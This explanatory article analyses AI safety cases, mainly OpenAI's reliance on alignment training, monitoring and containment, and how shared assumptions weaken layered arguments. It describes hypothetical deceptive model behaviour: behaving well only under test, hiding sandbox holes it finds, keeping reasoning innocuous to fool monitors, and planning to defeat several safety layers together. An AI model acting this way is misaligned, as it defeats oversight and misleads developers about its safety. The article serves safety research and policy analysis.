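| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 20.1% |

In the last column, adding a third leg hardly changes the total. Evidence that halved the doubt about the assumption would reduce the two-leg total from 20.8% to 10.9%.

In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied an argument with one leg based on testing and another on verification. In a plausible example, the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. But they found that adding a second leg can lower overall confidence even when all its evidence is favourable.

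This can happen when good results cast doubt on whatever produced them. Suppose a laboratory is 80% sure that its monitor can detect misbehaviour. A working monitor has a 50% chance of raising no alarm in a month, while a useless one never raises any. After a month without alarms, the laboratory's confidence in the monitor should fall to 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2), or about 67%.

A safety case is usually drawn as a tree, which can hide a shared assumption. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2026) points out that a tree does not show how a single factor can undermine several branches. A reader has to look for the same assumption under each branch.

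### What OpenAI's three parts have in common

All three parts of OpenAI's argument depend to some extent on the model not hiding its abilities or intentions. If the model recognizes a test, it can behave well until the test is over, which makes the evidence for alignment training look better than it should. It can search its own sandbox for holes and not report one it finds. It can also leave its plans out of its written reasoning, which deprives the monitor of the clearest sign of trouble.

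OpenAI has reason to doubt this assumption. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In a proposal published around the start of December, OpenAI reported that monitoring becomes harder as its models become more capable. If so, *s* grows with each generation, and a safety case reused unchanged for the next model becomes weaker.

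One of the September guidelines keeps alignment training from undermining monitoring. The automated graders that score a model's work during training should not have access to its step-by-step reasoning. If they penalized suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to misbehave without writing that reasoning down. Developers who follow the rule give up a chance to correct the model directly.

OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity, not just its written reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect this activity at every step and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The whole system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. It makes monitoring less dependent on what the model writes, but if the investigators examine only what the classifiers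 pass on, they won't see problems that the classifiers miss.

Containment depends least on the assumption. People can check whether a cable or a network route exists without asking the model. Even an untrustworthy model is useful for attacking a sandbox, because people can check any hole it reports. But a report of no holes depends on the model's honesty and effort, so the safety case should not count such a report as strong evidence.

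### Models that write the code around them

Containment loses some of this independence if models build it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The figure covers all kinds of code and does not show how much of Claude's code confines other models. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

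Whoever writes a sandbox's code can leave a gap in it. Unlike the seL4 proof, test attacks on the sandbox cannot rule this out, because a gap may open only under conditions that nobody tried. An AI that writes the code therefore stays in the TCB for containment, and the containment claim depends on that AI's alignment. If that AI is closely related to the model in training, two arguments in the safety case share an assumption that they did not share when people wrote the code.

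A gap like the DNS one matters even if it is an honest mistake, and a reviewer may be unable to tell whether it was deliberate. Human review helps only if reviewers have time to read the code, which becomes less likely as models produce more of it.

A laboratory can limit the problem by keeping the last barrier small enough for people to write or check in full. One candidate is OpenAI's "Control Room", which can halt output from a research project's models within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI built it into the system that runs the models, so it works even if a project has no off switch of its own. Researchers are also studying whether a weaker but more trusted model can check the work of a stronger one.

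### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Alignment training is itself a collection of techniques, and these can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven of them:

- **Human feedback:** People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they rate highly.
- **AI feedback:** Another model does the rating, following written principles.
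- **Weak-to-strong training:** A weaker supervisor's imperfect judgements train a more capable model.
- **Debate:** Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** Researchers find the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
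- **Iterated amplification:** A person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, whose combined work then trains a better one.

For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether any of seven conditions could make it fail. The first is that the technique makes a company's products slower or less capable, so the company may not use it. The second is extreme or sudden progress in capability. The third is that a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, and the fourth is that AI systems collude with each other. The fifth is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. The sixth is that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, and the seventh is that good behaviour learned in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

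In the table, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Unsafe generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
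| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models, but the same five conditions could make all three fail. A company that uses them together therefore has less protection than three techniques that fail independently would give. Debate and representation engineering are a better pair because only unsafe generalization could make both fail. It is still unknown whether debate works in practice or whether developers can combine it with current training methods.

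Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses apart from their cost. Dung and Mai think private laboratories are unlikely to accept this cost because they fear falling behind, but suggest that publicly funded projects could. Some entries in the table are debatable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the accompanying discussion it may be prone to both.

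Dung and Mai based the comparison on reasoning about the techniques, not on experiments, and they call it exploratory. It also gives no probabilities, and two techniques with the same weakness might still fail at different times. It doesn't cover monitoring and containment, which OpenAI's argument depends on heavily for now because OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training.

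### An adversary that plans around the layers

Looking for shared components and assumptions may not be enough if the model itself is the adversary. Unlike a flood or a software bug, a capable model that understood its surroundings could plan to make unrelated layers fail. It could behave well in tests, keep its reasoning innocuous and wait for a gap in the network settings. An analyst might find no common cause in the design, because only the model's plan would connect the failures.

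Layers can still help against such a model, because they force it to take more steps. Each step takes time and may expose the model. If a plan needs five steps and each has an independent 10% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

This benefit depends on what the laboratory does after the first alarm. If it only blocks that step and carries on, the model or another copy of it can try again. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the September guidelines but objects that they do not clearly count an attempt as an incident if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. This is a good objection, because a failed attempt is strong evidence against the alignment claim, even if it also shows that containment worked.

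### One strong argument or many weaker ones

Dung and Mai contrast two ways of seeking safety: finding a single technique so dependable that nothing else is needed, and combining several imperfect ones. In their example, the choice is between one technique that fails 1% of the time and ten that each fail 10% of the time. The ten are the better choice only if the chance that they all fail together is below 1%.

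A single strong argument also takes less work to check. Reviewers can mistake a long safety case for a strong one, and every additional leg gives them more assumptions to examine. But it is hard to find an argument strong enough to stand alone. In a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, which Dung and Mai cite, the researcher Neel Nanda argued that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is best seen as one layer among several. Dung and Mai also quote the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which found that no existing method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs.

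The choice depends on the property. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. Complete disconnection would be a strong argument, and one people can check, that a model in training never attacks an outside company over the internet. It would not protect against a model that puts a back door into code that staff later use elsewhere. Nobody has a single strong argument that covers that broader danger, so a laboratory has to combine weaker ones and look for what they share.

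The large companies have mostly chosen to combine safeguards. OpenAI describes its approach as defence in depth, relying more on sandboxing and monitoring during training and more on alignment after release. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety applies the same principle to misuse of its models. Anthropic's 2025 policy focused on the safety argument. *All the lab's AI safety plans* reports that the policy called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level.

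### From guidelines to practice

By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced, and it acknowledged that its stricter requirements slow down releases. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

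Outsiders have also begun to examine some of the claims. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, for assessments that it says complement its safety cases. Over four months, a team of six from Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not lead models to do so.
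- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The middle two claims depend partly on the last, since tests and usage records reveal little about subversion that nobody can detect. Apollo assesses detectability separately so that readers can judge how far to rely on the other results. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

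OpenAI's December proposal would extend the idea to the whole industry. Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want every developer to prove that it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to cross a set level of capability. They suggest that the criteria for the first level focus on whether people can monitor the models. This is a sensible place to start, because the rest of the argument depends most on the assumption that they can.

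The levels may be hard to define. OpenAI favours perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures.

No regulator is known to have adopted the September guidelines by early December 2026. Florida's attorney general had asked a court, as part of a wider case against OpenAI, to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approved its safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could give safety cases a common form. OpenAI's December proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. For now, only people who work for OpenAI or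 sit on its foundation's board can reject an OpenAI safety case.
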